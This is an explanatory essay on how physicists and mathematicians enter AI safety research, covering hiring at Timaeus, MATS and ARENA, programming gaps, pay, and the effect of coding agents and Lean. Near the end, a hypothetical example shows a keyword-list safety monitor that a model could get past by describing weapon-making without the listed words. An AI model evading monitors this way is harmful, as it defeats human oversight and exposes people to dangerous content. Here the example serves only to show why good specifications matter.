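The scientists Timaeus hired in 2025 and January 2026 were to run experiments in PyTorch or similar software, on models ranging from toys with hundreds of parameters to models with billions. Since July 2024, every Timaeus advertisement for a research assistant or scientist has also asked for a detailed log of experiments and their results. The log matters particularly because the wrong sampler settings can make an estimate meaningless. Timaeus also asks for clear technical writing, and its April 2026 hiring round required this of theorists too.

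In 2023 the group was mainly looking for engineers, though it encouraged talented theorists to apply. By April 2026 it wanted an experimentalist, a theorist and a specialist in sampling. Programming was only a plus for the theorist, who still had to be able to connect formal results to empirical predictions. A larger organisation can divide the labour this way, but a theorist working alone still has to write the code.

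After the 2023 call closed, the organisers published their impressions of the 70 applications and said they planned to interview ten people. Their main advice was to make past projects easy to find and understand. More than half of the applicants could have improved their chances by tidying their profile on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, or by making a personal site. Many applicants came from data science, and the organisers advised many of them to do a project in interpretability or a related area first, because using machine learning is "actually pretty different" from researching it. This advice is also relevant to physicists who plan to spend a few years in data science as preparation for safety research.

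These impressions come from one small hiring round, and the organisers said they had almost certainly made mistakes. Still, they had read the applications, so their comments are better evidence than a list of requirements.

### Software and speed

These programmes and employers check most directly for weak programming, a gap that the Institute of Physics also noted in Britain. ARENA's figures suggest that academics can learn the basics in weeks. Its participants became much more confident with PyTorch, and they were even more confident that they could build a small transformer from scratch, with ratings that rose from 6.6 to 9.2. But ARENA had already selected people who could program. Learning to write code that colleagues can build on for months takes longer. In *Research Engineer* (2025), Timaeus wanted someone who had already built research infrastructure and could balance rigour with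 the organisation's pace.

The pace of AI research is also a difficulty. *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) is by a physicist who left a postdoc at Berkeley for Anthropic in October 2024 and moved to Google DeepMind a year later. The physicist writes that AI "moves insanely fast" compared with physics, but found this mostly exciting because research affected leading models almost immediately. The work also felt familiar. The physicist compared it to the early study of heat, when people found reliable laws such as Boyle's by systematic experiment, long before they understood what heat was. The account concerns AI research in general, not safety in particular. It is also a happy account by someone whom two leading companies had hired, and someone who found the pace unbearable and went back to physics would be less likely to write about it.

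Six of ARENA's 26 participants thought the course was too short, mostly because they wanted time to catch up or to review and organise what they had learned. People trained in a cumulative subject would naturally want this. The other 20, many of them also academics, thought the length was right. The habit of working slowly may therefore be less of an obstacle than people assume, at least among those who choose an intensive course.

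### Elegant problems and too little data

The same physicist thinks theoretical physics is excellent training but has had too few experiments for years. Without them, it is hard to judge a theory's importance objectively, and disagreements that an experiment could settle drag on. This was one reason the physicist left. It also suggests that theorists may arrive with little practice in giving up a beautiful idea, because they have rarely seen data overturn one.

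The researcher who leads an agent foundations project at MATS sees something similar in mathematicians. This mentor says an applicant's suitability is roughly proportional to philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill. With each skill rated from 0 to 10, someone with 9 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy would score 18, while someone with 6 in both would score 36. The mentor thinks a person with great mathematical depth and no philosophy could still be an acceptable fit, but might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful or interesting. Since this is a concern even in theoretical work, the risk is surely greater in experimental work, where researchers can run a quick test instead of proving a theorem.

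Nanda goes further in the empirical direction, advising researchers to explore before settling on a hypothesis and warning them about elegant methods. For a mathematician, this means spending the first days of a project plotting results and reading a model's outputs, before there is anything to prove. It also means running the simplest method first and keeping a more sophisticated one only if it does better. The dispute over S₅ networks shows the risk of trusting an elegant explanation too early.

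Nanda's advice is arguably about a different kind of work from that done in the theory programmes. MATS offers its theory track on the assumption that experiments on current models won't settle some of the hardest problems. It expects results to take longer and wants people who can keep working on a question while they look for the right way to formalise it. A physicist who hates quick experiments may do well there, but shouldn't expect to be good at evaluations too.

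### Starting again at the bottom

Established academics who change fields can lose considerable status and income. Under the MATS multiplier, for example, ten years of excellent work in a distant field may count for only 60% of what similar work in AI safety would. In courses like ARENA, postdocs may also program in pairs with undergraduates.

A doctorate in machine learning doesn't guarantee a smooth entry either. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* is by someone who wrongly assumed in 2022 that a doctorate in progress and wide reading in AI safety would make it easy to find a job. After running several hiring rounds at Apollo Research, they explained that there were far more good applicants than jobs, so employers could choose people able to contribute almost immediately. A physicist who needs six months to become useful is at a disadvantage in such a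 market, however promising they are in the long run.

Pay used to make this worse. The 2023 developmental interpretability positions paid $17.50 an hour, or about $35,000 a year. One reader pointed out that this was less than a typical graduate student earned. Another, a doctoral student getting about $40,000 a year, said a doctorate at least ended in a qualification recognised everywhere. The organisers replied that they were paying themselves even less. By April 2026, Timaeus was offering salaries of $80,000 to $200,000, so the financial sacrifice there is now much smaller.

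In April 2026, Timaeus was launching a fellowship for tenured faculty and other senior researchers who want to contribute while keeping their academic posts. For a professor, this is a much less drastic move than Tsimerman's. Timaeus was also open to hiring research leads, especially people who had supervised graduate students.

### What coding agents and theorem provers change

Coding agents should help people whose main weakness is programming. Suppose a project takes an experienced researcher 10 days of coding and 5 days of planning and checking. With agents, the coding would take 1 day, but planning and checking would take 7 because the researcher would have to inspect the agents' work.

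| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced researcher | 15 days | 8 days |
| Newcomer who codes at half the speed | 25 days | 9 days |
| Newcomer who plans and checks at half the speed | 20 days | 15 days |

The slow coder used to need 67% more time than the experienced researcher and now needs about 13% more. But the slow checker's disadvantage has grown from 33% to 88%. The table separates coding from checking, which understates the disadvantage of people who can't program, because finding out why a result looks too good often requires reading the code.

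In a test reported in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. But the test suggests that a newcomer with excellent agents and poor judgement could now produce a complete study that experts wouldn't accept.

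Timaeus has drawn a similar conclusion about its own work. It says researchers who direct AI assistants need to judge work they didn't do, notice which parts are likely to be wrong, and set tasks so that the results are easy to verify. It compares this to supervising graduate students, and gives extra credit to applicants who have done that. This favours senior academics, who may have lost some status by changing fields. However, a geometry professor who has learned where a student's proof is likely to fail may have no idea where to look for problems in an experiment.

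AI is also making one of mathematicians' strengths, the ability to prove theorems, less scarce. Models can now prove some research-level theorems, and Timaeus already uses AI assistants for theoretical calculations. It particularly values theorists who can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Once a proof is in Lean, nobody has to read it line by line, and an AI agent can keep trying until the checker accepts one. Experiments have no equivalent check, so the effort needed to produce a correct proof may fall faster than the effort needed to run a trustworthy experiment.

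A computer can't check whether a theorem is about the right thing. Suppose someone wants to prove that a monitor catches every dangerous output and defines "dangerous" as containing a word from a fixed list. The proof would be easy and Lean would accept it, but a model could still explain how to make a weapon without using any of those words. Finding a better definition requires knowing how models behave and what people are afraid of. That is close to what the MATS mentor means by philosophical skill, and a mathematician who has it will probably remain useful for longer than one who is only good at proofs.

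Selection processes have only partly adjusted to coding agents. In July 2024 Timaeus already expected candidates to use language models in its coding interview, and by April 2026 its coding assessment was optional but encouraged. But MATS still gave engineering four times the weight of mathematics in its summer 2026 empirical track, and ARENA still tests applicants' programming. A theorist who plans to leave the coding to agents may therefore still have to learn Python to be admitted.
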